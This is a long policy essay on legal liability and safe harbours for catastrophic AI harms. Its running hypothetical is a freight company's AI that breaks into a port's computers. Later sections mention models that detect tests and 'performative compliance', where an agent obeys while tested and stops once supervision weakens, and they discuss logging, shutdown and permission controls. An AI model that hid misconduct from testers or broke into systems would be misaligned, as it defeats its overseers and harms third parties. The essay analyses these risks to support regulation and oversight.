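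The law also makes reactor owners take on all liability to the public, so victims need not work out whether a designer or parts supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must give up most of their legal defences. Because the owners bear the liability, suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident.

The industry would raise the $15 billion only after an accident. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each owner to show every year that it could pay its part, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If an owner fails to pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, claim the money back from the owner's property and suspend its licence. Owners pay at most about $24.7 million per reactor per year for each accident, so raising the full amount would take seven yearly instalments, and victims of a very large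 accident could wait a long time.

The first layer has worked well in practice. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer, so nobody knows how well the levy would work.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry's liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

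### Applying the nuclear model to AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the scheme for developers of the most advanced AI models. They alone would be strictly liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what they owe. Trout doubts that a cap far above roughly $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly discourage them from building models.

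He argues for compulsory insurance partly because the developers who take the lead may be the ones who most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay each year for risks they would otherwise ignore. He also expects insurers to act almost like regulators. In most markets insurers compete, so each is reluctant to pay for safety research that its rivals can use. For catastrophic AI risks they would probably have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do, and could then share the cost of research and inspections.

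The nuclear industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to join. Trout reports that the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling the utility's board and the government regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

AI would be harder to inspect than a nuclear reactor, which stays in one place and has an owner the regulator knows. Someone can copy a model in minutes and run it in another country, so the scheme would work best if it covered only a few large developers that the government could identify.

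Nuclear law puts liability on the operator, whose nearest equivalent in the invented case is the freight company. Trout would put it on the developer instead, because operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. The drawback, as with the Future of Life Institute's model bill, is that the freight company's careless owner would probably pay nothing. The law could still give the port a single defendant to sue while letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless owner.

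### Making other AI firms pay

A disaster could also bankrupt the developer. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one leading AI firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other leading firms must pay the rest. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, modelled the scheme on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

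Riskier firms would pay more. Friedman suggests measuring risk with a formula that includes a firm's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer with $50 billion caused $80 billion of damage, and the formula divided the remaining $30 billion among three rivals in the ratio 5:3:2. The rivals would owe $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion.

Friedman wants the formula to reward safety, but those three inputs mostly measure size. A firm that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before. The formula would need to include a more direct measure of safety, such as the results of independent tests.

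He expects firms to watch one another because each could lose money through its rivals' mistakes. They might agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits or set up a mutual insurer that charged careless members more. They would also have a reason to share tools for controlling AI, which a firm might otherwise keep to itself or not develop at all. Competition law could block this cooperation, so he suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements.

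The nuclear inspection body's record makes this plausible, but its inspectors can enter the plants, while AI firms guard their methods closely. A firm with no access to a rival's tests could do little except complain. Firms might also use the agreements to burden smaller competitors. A legislature that adopts the scheme should therefore create an independent inspector whom every firm must let in.

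One objection is moral hazard: a firm may take more risks if its rivals bear part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the firm at fault had spent everything it had. He acknowledges that bankruptcy might destroy a firm that was about to make a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. If the levy started earlier, the law could treat the rivals' payments as a loan and deny the firm at fault government grants and safe harbours. He adds that judgment-proof firms already leave the public to bear the losses they cannot cover, whereas under his scheme those losses would fall on other AI firms, which can at least put pressure on them.

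The levy also needs a limit. If a rival in the example owned only $5 billion, a $9 billion bill would bankrupt it too, and the remaining firms would have to cover the shortfall. Nuclear law avoids this by capping the levy at about $158 million per reactor.

Friedman's scheme would not help the port. The developer can pay its own share, and the freight company and the hosting firm, which can't pay, are not leading AI developers. To cover AI-run companies, the statute would have to make the levy available whenever any liable principal or company could not pay. Developers would object to covering strangers' debts, but they could reduce that risk by refusing to supply uninsured companies.

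### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Some disasters would cost more than a whole industry could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes charging developers for these risks before a disaster happens. When a smaller accident revealed a risk of harm too large to compensate, the court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's actual loss.

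Suppose a model has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster through the same fault. The developer has $50 billion, so it could not pay the other $950 billion of the disaster's cost, which averages $95 million a year. To make the developer bear this cost, a court would have to award $950 million in punitive damages after each small accident, because one happens only every ten years on average.

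A developer could respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. If it cut the yearly chance of a small accident to 1%, its average yearly bill would fall to $9.5 million unless the courts raised the award tenfold. Weil recognises this problem and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

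The courts would also need reliable estimates of very small probabilities. In the example, the award would be ten times larger if an expert put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1%, and no one has data that could show which estimate was right.

American law would have to change as well. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. He thinks judges could make these changes but that legislatures are more likely to. Even a statute might violate the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual loss would be lawful, and the award in the example is 95 times the loss. The Court was partly concerned with giving defendants fair warning, so awards set by a formula published in advance might be more likely to be upheld.

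The proposal is mainly about deterrence. The punitive damages would normally go to the victim of the small accident, leaving less for the victims of a later disaster. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages, and a legislature could put that share into a compensation fund.

When a reader suggested in an online discussion that joint and several liability would solve the problem of losses too large to pay, Weil replied that it raises the amount victims can collect by less than tenfold. That is right when a large developer is already a defendant. In the invented case, adding the other three defendants to the developer raises the most victims can collect from $50 billion to $50.7 billion. But if the freight company were the only defendant, adding the others would raise it from $20 million to $50.7 billion, more than 2,500 times as much. Joint and several liability can therefore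 help victims of an AI-run company a great deal in a $2 billion accident but hardly at all in a $1 trillion one.

### What no scheme can pay for

Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That is about 1,000 times the nuclear fund and more than 300 times what the four defendants own. Only a government could pay a substantial part of such a loss, and it would raise the money by taxing or borrowing from people who include the victims. Trout proposes that governments insure the risks that private insurers cannot. Charging developers for this insurance could also encourage them to take care, but governments would have to set the price without any record of similar disasters.

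Most of these schemes also pay nothing if nobody can find out whose AI did the damage. A legislature can fix this more easily. In the United Kingdom, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers, and AI developers could fund a similar one.

No fund would help after a disaster that killed everyone or left no working courts. The prospect of punitive damages might make such a disaster less likely, but Weil accepts that the prospect would do little if developers expected no smaller accidents first. For those risks, a legislature has to rely on safety rules that apply before anyone trains or runs the model.

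## What compliance should excuse

A legislature that sets safety rules for AI must also decide what a firm gains by following them. Suppose the developer in the invented case ran every test the law required, and its model broke into the port anyway. If compliance excuses the developer completely, the port bears most of the $2 billion loss. If compliance doesn't reduce liability at all, a firm that could never pay for such a loss has little financial reason to run the tests.

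### Six kinds of protection

The table lists the main forms a safe harbour can take, from weakest to strongest, and shows what the port would collect under each, in millions of dollars. In each case, the developer was careless despite complying, and the other three defendants have no protection. The $100 million cap is an example.

| What compliance gives the developer | Port collects under joint and several liability | Port collects under several liability |
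|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care, for the court to weigh | 2,000 | 700 |
| A rebuttable presumption of care | 2,000 if the port disproves it, 700 if not | 700 or 400 |
| No punitive damages | 2,000 | 700 |
| Several liability instead of joint and several | 1,000 | 700 |
| A cap of $100 million | 800 | 500 |
| Immunity | 700 | 400 |

The value of a presumption depends on who holds the evidence. To disprove it, the port has to show what went wrong in testing, and the developer has the test records. Unless the statute makes the developer hand them over, the presumption may work almost like immunity.

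If compliance excused owners from punitive damages, the port would lose none of its compensation, so this is the reward a legislature could offer with the least sacrifice. But it would undo any scheme like Weil's that uses punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable risks.

A high cap can protect the developer less than several liability does. If the cap were $1 billion, the port would collect $1.7 billion under joint and several liability.

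The statute must also specify how the protection affects the other defendants. Under joint and several liability, the port could take all of the owner's $600 million, which is twice the owner's share. If the owner could then claim contribution from the immune developer, it would recover $300 million, and the port could collect that too. Under several liability, the port's recovery depends on whether the court still assigns the developer 15% of the fault. If the court has to divide all the fault among the other three, the owner's share rises to about 18%, and the port collects $453 million instead of $400 million.

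### How courts treat compliance now

American courts generally give compliance only the weakest of these effects. They treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself but obeying it only as evidence of reasonable care, according to the law review article *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*. They reason that such rules set a minimum level of care. Critics have asked courts and legislatures to give compliance more weight, but the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American product liability law, largely kept the existing approach.

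European law has a similar imbalance. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage. Compliance excuses the manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

The classic American case concerns an industry's customs rather than a statute. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The tugs had missed the evening forecast because their captains' private radios did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, so the tugs' owner had done no less than most of its competitors.

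Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs responsible anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what everyone in the business does, but said a whole industry could have "unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. A federal statute on ships' radios required transmitters for calling for help, but Hand thought it irrelevant to whether the tugs should have been able to hear a forecast. Similarly, a developer that had passed every required test for biological weapons could not rely on those tests in a case about a break-in.

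Official approval counts for more than an industry's habits, but it is not a complete defence either. In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates this risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, which warned of gangrene but not specifically about injecting the drug directly into a vein.

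The trial judge told the jury that it could consider the manufacturer's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warning was adequate. The jury awarded $7.4 million. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that a lay jury should not replace the judgement of an expert agency, and that the FDA's approval overrode state law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) rejected this argument 6–3. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and a manufacturer is always responsible for its label. The evidence included at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s, but the trial court found that the FDA had given the question no more than passing attention.

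Wyeth's argument would have been stronger if the FDA had studied those reports and decided that a further warning would do more harm than good. Unlike a jury, which sees only the injured patient, an agency can also weigh the interests of patients whom the drug helps. A drafter could therefore give approval more weight where the regulator had examined the particular danger and had all the developer's evidence. Even then, the approval should not cover dangers that the developer discovers after release.

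The case also shows why a federal AI statute should specify how it affects state claims. Congress had not said that FDA approval of a drug would block state claims, and the Court gave little weight to the FDA's view that it did.

### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, takes the strong form. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

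The bill would protect the developers of these models from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also happen because the model either causes or materially helps the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or does something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. The port's loss would very probably qualify, since the damage was $2 billion and an AI broke into the port's computers on its own.

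A developer would escape liability for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model, summarising its safety assessments and how it had dealt with the risks they found.

The protocol must describe, among other things, how the developer tests for danger, which results would make it act, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But a high-level summary is enough, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The bill does not require any particular test or set a pass mark, so a developer could qualify with weak tests as long as it described and ran them. Hand's objection to letting an industry set its own standard applies even more strongly when each firm sets its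 own.

A developer need not publish either document if it does not reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially in abilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to follow the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or signs an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The model does not have to do well in that evaluation. Complying with another state's similar law would also count, and the whole Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

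In the invented case the developer was careless but not reckless, so it would pay nothing if it had met the bill's other conditions. The port's recovery would fall from $2 billion to $700 million under joint and several liability, and from $700 million to $400 million under several liability. Even if the port had telephoned the developer during the attack and nobody had acted, the developer would keep its immunity unless ignoring the call was reckless, because the bill only requires it to have followed its protocol before release.

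The $1 billion threshold can perversely leave a victim with less compensation for a larger loss. If the break-in had done $990 million of damage, the developer would have no immunity, and under joint and several liability the port could recover the full amount. If it had done $1 billion, the developer would be immune, and the port could recover only the $700 million that the other defendants have. The port would then want to prove that its loss fell below the threshold, and the developer would want to prove that it didn't. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses the same property-damage threshold for the opposite purpose, making developers strictly liable above it.

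SB 3444 also protects the developer whatever role it played in the disaster. If the developer had owned the freight company and set the AI's instructions, it could argue that the immunity covered its liability as an owner. A drafter should limit any protection for developers to claims about how they trained, tested or supplied the model.

### The argument over SB 3444

OpenAI supported the bill at first, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Common rules would help a developer that otherwise has to follow fifty different sets, but states can agree on the same tests and reports without giving anyone immunity.

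Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates its scope, since developers would remain liable for smaller accidents and for reckless conduct. Lior made a more precise criticism, telling Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intention would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Weil objected to giving developers nearly total protection from the most extreme losses in return for meeting a weak requirement.

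By May OpenAI had changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate from OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who said "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and had said nothing about the safe harbour. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which required outside auditors to check whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

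SB 3444 had not left committee by June. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. The law sets reporting standards for models that bring in more than $500 million a year, the Daily Herald reports. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties such as the port to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

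Dean Ball makes a fuller case for a safe harbour in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He expects courts to start holding software developers liable, and fears that unrestricted lawsuits would slow innovation. Under one of his compromises, developers would accept a central regulator in return for immunity or a strict limit on what they owe. Under another, the industry or a standards body would write best practices, and following them would protect a company from liability. A start-up with a better idea could ignore them and rely on its insurance instead. Ball admits that regulators are open to political pressure and that courts tend to gradually weaken legal limits on liability.

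He also argues that liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers disregard losses of that size. If he is right, a safe harbour would reduce safety only slightly, and the legislature could improve safety more by making firms follow good standards. But the port would still lose its compensation. When Ball suggested that contracts should settle most AI liability, one of his readers made the related objection that a bystander like the port has no contract with the developer.

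Rocket launches and COVID vaccines, which Ball cites as technologies that benefited from liability waivers, are not good precedents for leaving the port uncompensated. American law requires the businesses involved in a launch to waive claims against one another, but bystanders can still sue, and the launch company must carry insurance to cover their claims. Congress gave vaccine makers immunity but also set up a compensation programme, though it has paid few people.

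### The same protection can make one firm safer and another more dangerous

Suppose a firm would be strictly liable for the $2 billion loss. A first precaution costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the loss from 1% to 0.6%. A second costs another $5 million a year and cuts the chance further, to 0.3%. Both are worth their cost to society, because the first prevents an average of $8 million of damage a year and the second $6 million.

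As in Shavell's model, though, the firm counts only what it could lose itself. If it can lose at most *M*, the first precaution saves it 0.4% × *M* a year and the second saves it 0.3% × *M*. It will therefore pay for the first only if *M* is more than $1.25 billion, and for the second only if *M* is more than about $1.67 billion.

Now suppose that a firm gets immunity once it has taken the first precaution. That precaution saves the firm its whole expected bill, 1% × *M*, so any firm that could lose more than $500 million will buy it. But the second precaution no longer saves any firm money.

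| Most the firm can lose | What it buys when liable | What it buys with immunity after the first precaution | Yearly chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (a rich firm with no co-defendants) | Both | The first | Rises from 0.3% to 0.6% |
| $1.3 billion (the developer's final bill in the invented case) | The first | The first | Stays at 0.6% |
| $600 million (the owner's assets) | Neither | The first | Falls from 1% to 0.6% |
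| $20 million (the freight company's assets) | Neither | Neither | Stays at 1% |

The safe harbour does the most harm when the firm is rich. The firm saves $5 million a year by skipping the second precaution, which exposes other people to an extra $6 million of damage a year on average, and those people can no longer recover any of their losses from the firm.

The owner is in the opposite position. The first precaution would reduce its expected bill by only $2.4 million a year, so it would not spend $5 million on the precaution just to reduce its liability. It would do so in exchange for immunity, which is worth $6 million a year to it. This might not cost the port anything, because under joint and several liability the developer would have to cover the $600 million that the owner no longer paid.

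Immunity for the developer in the invented case would not improve safety. The developer already has reason to take the first precaution, and it would not take the second with or without immunity, because the owner and the other defendants pay part of the loss. Immunity would only move $1.3 billion of the cost from the developer to the port. A drafter who offers every firm the same protection is therefore likely to give developers too much while doing nothing about the freight company, for which immunity is worth only $200,000 a year.

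Raising the standard does not solve this. If immunity required both precautions, the rich firm would buy both, but the owner would buy neither, because it would have to spend $10 million a year to avoid an expected bill of $6 million.

All this assumes that the regulator chose precautions that work. If the first one were useless, the owner would still buy it for the immunity, and the port would be no safer. The calculation also changes under negligence, because a court might decide that reasonable care required both precautions. Immunity after the first would then replace the court's standard with a lower one. But a developer often cannot tell in advance what a court will require, and so may do too much or too little. A published standard removes some of that guesswork, which helps even a rich firm.

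### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

A 1995 Michigan law gave drug makers close to full immunity. A maker was not liable for injuries from a drug if the FDA had approved it and the maker sold it with the approved labelling. The protection did not apply if the maker had bribed an official, or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have kept the drug off the market. Other states give drug makers less protection. Texas, for example, presumes that FDA-approved warnings are adequate, while New Jersey generally bars punitive damages for approved drugs.

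Michigan's immunity law blocked its residents' lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims across the United States. Michigan sued Merck to recover what the state's health programme for poorer residents had spent on Vioxx, but in 2011 the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the immunity blocked that claim too.

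The exception for fraud also proved hard to use. In 2004 one federal appeals court held that a claimant could not rely on it unless the FDA had found the fraud. Another disagreed in 2006, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court split four to four, which left the conflict unresolved. Any AI safe harbour that excludes developers who mislead a regulator should let the court that hears the victim's claim decide whether they did. Otherwise the exception depends on the regulator investigating its own past approvals.

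Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023, effective February 2024. Its experience is good evidence about compensation but almost no evidence about safety. Drug makers sell the same pills throughout the country, and Michigan has only about 3% of the population, so a company that still faced lawsuits elsewhere had little reason to take less care because of immunity in one state. Similarly, an Illinois safe harbour for AI models sold everywhere would probably have little effect on how developers behaved but reduce what Illinois victims could collect.

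### A cap that a safety breach removes

American oil spill law makes the protection depend on what caused the spill. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the company responsible for a spill strictly liable, but limits the damages it owes. In 2010 the limit for an offshore well was $75 million, plus the full cost of the clean-up. The company loses the limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. Breaches by its employees and contractors also count.

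The oil spill rule would help victims more than Illinois's SB 3444. Under the bill, if the developer had published and followed its own plan, the port would need evidence of recklessness. Under the oil spill rule, the port would only have to find a safety violation that led to the break-in. If the developer's liability were capped at $100 million, finding one would raise the port's recovery from $800 million to $2 billion. A missed filing deadline would not remove the cap, because it would not have caused the damage.

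The largest test of the law ended without a ruling on the cap. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the biggest marine oil spill in American history. BP, which owned most of the well, told the court that it would not rely on the $75 million limit. It agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, and its total bill, including fines and clean-up, passed $60 billion. In 2014 a federal judge found it grossly negligent.

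BP probably had little to gain from fighting for the cap, since investigators of a large accident will usually find some broken rule. Such a cap is therefore likely to protect companies mainly after smaller accidents or bad luck. That seems sensible, but insurers and investors cannot count on the cap in the cases that worry them most. Victims also depended on BP's wealth, since removing the cap would have gained them nothing if the company had only $20 million.

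Large tanker spills became rarer after 1990. The law that contained the liability rule also required new tankers to have double hulls, so the decline is poor evidence that the rule made anyone more careful.

A drafter who copies this rule should not count an AI's lawbreaking as the developer's, because the cap, like the shipowners' cap, would then disappear after any deliberate break-in. The cap should instead depend on whether the developer followed rules addressed to it, such as duties to run certain tests or respond to warnings.

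### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 because it worried, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that fear of lawsuits would stop companies from selling anti-terrorism technology. A seller can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review its product. If the department approves the product, the seller's liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry. The seller also owes no punitive damages, and owes only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

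A seller that passes a second, stricter review is presumed to have a complete defence. Victims can rebut this presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

The basic level has an advantage over SB 3444 because it requires insurance to back the cap on liability. If the developer in the invented case had to carry $500 million of insurance and owed no more than that, the port would collect $1.2 billion under joint and several liability, or 60% of its loss. Under several liability, the cap would not reduce what the port collects, because the developer's $300 million share is below it.

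The Act's treatment of users would be a poor template for AI-run companies. Under the department's rules, victims can sue only the seller of the approved product, not the businesses that buy and use it. If a developer earned the same protection for its model, the freight company and its owner might escape liability as well, even if they had taken no precautions.

MGM Resorts tried to use this feature after a gunman in one of its Las Vegas hotels fired on a concert crowd in October 2017. In 2018 it sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that it owed them nothing and pointing out that a security firm at the concert had the department's approval. The case settled for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the Act applied. The department has approved hundreds of products, so companies value the protection. But nobody has shown that the protection makes the products better,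 and nobody knows how its higher level would work after a disaster.

### Offering the right protection to the right firm

For a wealthy developer, compliance should count as evidence of reasonable care. It could also rule out punitive damages, unless the legislature needs them to deal with uninsurable risks. A careless developer would still pay compensation, so it would have a reason to do more than the required tests. If the legislature wants to offer more protection, a liability cap is better than immunity, provided the cap is backed by compulsory insurance and the developer loses it after a relevant safety breach.

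Stronger protection makes more sense for an owner that could not pay the full debt, but it has to be strong enough to change what the owner does. With a $500 million cap, the freight company's owner would still lose money by taking the first precaution. It would spend $5 million a year and face an expected bill of $3 million (0.6% of $500 million), for a total of $8 million, compared with $6 million if it did nothing. The precaution would save the owner money only if the cap were below about $167 million. A legislature should offer a cap that low only if an insurer or a jointly liable developer can pay the rest of the port's losses.

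No safe harbour will persuade the freight company itself to take precautions, because it has so little to lose. The simplest answer is to make the first precaution a condition of operating and shut down companies that do not take it. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that regulation and liability often work better together than either does alone, because a minimum standard applies even to firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, while liability gives richer firms a reason to do more than the minimum.

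## What an owner or developer must do to earn protection

A safe harbour gives a firm a reason to follow safety rules, but also to fake compliance. In the hypothetical case, the owner would pay for a $5 million precaution only if the cap on liability were very low, and a cap that low would also tempt an owner to fake compliance. The legislature therefore has to decide what counts as compliance and who checks it.

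### Four levels of evidence

A statute can ask for four kinds of evidence, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Evidence | What someone checks | How the break-in could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the firm described its safety measures | The owner publishes a plan that never mentions other firms' computers |
| Audited process | Whether the firm followed its own procedures | The owner follows that plan perfectly |
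| Certificate for the system | Whether a particular version passed set tests | The owner gives the AI new passwords after it passes |
| Measured behaviour in use | What the AI did at work | The AI's first serious misconduct is the break-in |

The most common requirement is to publish reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that AI laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts all focus on safety frameworks that developers must write and publish. Publishing a weak plan lets outsiders criticise it but doesn't improve it.

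An audited process can still produce a dangerous product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system, but announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, although they had to act on signs of trouble. Because PIP had gone bankrupt, victims sued the certifier, and a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

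Testing the product itself is better, unless the product can detect the test. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect the official laboratory test and run their full pollution controls only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, without anyone having programmed them to do so.

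The best evidence of what an AI does is its behaviour in use, but this evidence is available only after the AI is deployed. It is most useful when minor misconduct comes before serious misconduct. If the freight company's AI tried a forbidden password in March and broke into the port in June, an owner who read the logs could have stopped it in April.

### Law-following AI

Compliance by design means building an AI system that obeys the law and its limits and can be shown to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them.

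The law already expects this of human agents, who remain responsible for their own lawbreaking when they act for someone else. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review, explains that O'Keefe and colleagues build on this rule because it stops principals from profiting from harm their agents do to others. An AI built to follow the law would refuse to break into the port even though the freight company has too little to lose to be deterred by liability.

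Such an AI would have to obey a specified set of laws, not every law. In an earlier series of posts, O'Keefe defined a law-following AI as one that complies with "some defined set" of human rules, and *Law-Following AI 1* includes his reply to a reader that covering all laws would be hard and unnecessary. A freight company's list might include the laws on computer misuse, criminal damage, fraud, customs and sanctions. The list also has to specify whose laws apply. If an American company's AI attacks a Dutch port, both American and Dutch law should apply to the AI.

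Unclear laws are harder to follow. *Law-Following AI 1* explains that, under O'Keefe's definition, the AI interprets the law as a lawyer would and assumes that the law applies to it as it would to a human. Suppose the port forgot to change the factory password on its crane software. The AI might find that the password works and reason that the port had left the system open to anyone. A simple rule would be for the AI to refuse any action with more than a 5% chance of being illegal. That would prevent the break-in, but it would also block many ordinary customs declarations, because experts often disagree about how to classify goods.

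A better rule would account for the possible harm. The AI could go ahead with a doubtful customs code and record its reasoning, because the company can correct a mistake later. It would have to ask a named human before using the crane password, and refuse if nobody answered. The record would show who approved the plan, which would help the port prove fault.

Treating the AI like a human leaves two gaps, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). Many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to AI, and some conduct is harmless when humans do it but damaging at an AI's speed or scale. For example, one dispatcher who checks a port's booking page every minute does no harm, but 10,000 agents checking it every second could crash it. A safe harbour therefore needs some limits that existing law does not contain, such as a maximum rate of requests.

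### How to test obedience

A tester could give the AI jobs in which the illegal route is quicker, and then order it to take that route. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want this kind of check before a government entrusts an agent with its powers, because they think the agent should obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. The tests should also include legal jobs that look suspicious, since otherwise an AI that refused every job would pass.

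Tests are good at finding common misconduct but poor at ruling out rare disasters. Suppose the freight company's AI handles 10,000 shipments a year, with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in. That is about one break-in per million shipments. If the chance of a break-in on each shipment is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

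After *n* trials without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate per trial is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the yearly chance of a disaster is no more than 1% would take about 3 million such trials, and showing that a precaution had cut it to 0.2% would take 15 million. The trials would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the AI behaved the same way in both.

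Testers can find more misconduct by looking for conditions that provoke it than by sampling ordinary shipments. But if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical review of law-following AI, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent may obey during tests and stop once supervision weakens. It therefore recommends continued monitoring after deployment. An owner can also use limits that don't depend on the AI's obedience. If the AI has no connection to other firms' control systems, it is much less likely to break into them, whatever goals it has learned.

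### The owner's duties and the developer's duties

Each party should earn protection only by taking precautions within its control. The owner cannot inspect the model's training, and the developer usually cannot see which passwords the owner hands over. If one certificate covered both, a careless owner could be protected because the developer was careful.

The owner's first duty is to limit the AI's permissions to what its work requires. The freight company's AI needs to book berths and pay port fees, so it should have accounts that allow only those things, with a spending limit on each. Separate software that the AI cannot edit should enforce these restrictions.

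The owner should also keep logs where the AI cannot alter them, and have someone review them. No one could read every entry, but software can flag attempts to use an unknown password or contact an unfamiliar computer so that a person can follow up. The statute should set a deadline for that follow-up, because a warning is of little use if it sits unread for a month.

Someone must also be able to shut the AI down at any hour. That means testing the shutdown regularly and arranging it with the hosting firm, whose servers may be running the AI. Stopping everything at once could cause an accident if ships are already moving, so the owner needs a backup plan for finishing urgent jobs safely. The company should also hold the required capital or insurance all year. An owner who lets the policy lapse should lose the cap from that day, because the port would then have no insurance to collect.

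Before release, the developer should test whether the model breaks rules when doing so helps with its task, publish the failures it finds, and protect the model from theft. It should also give customers tools to restrict the model and record its actions, since an owner cannot log actions the software does not report. After release, the developer should investigate warnings from customers and victims, fix serious faults, and notify everyone using the affected version.

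Some of the owner's and developer's duties overlap. For example, if the developer warns that the model sometimes tries to guess passwords and the owner ignores the warning, the owner should lose its protection. The developer may keep its own protection, provided the warning was clear and no fix was reasonably available. Listing a dangerous fault in a long document should not count as a clear warning.

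### How California removed the protection

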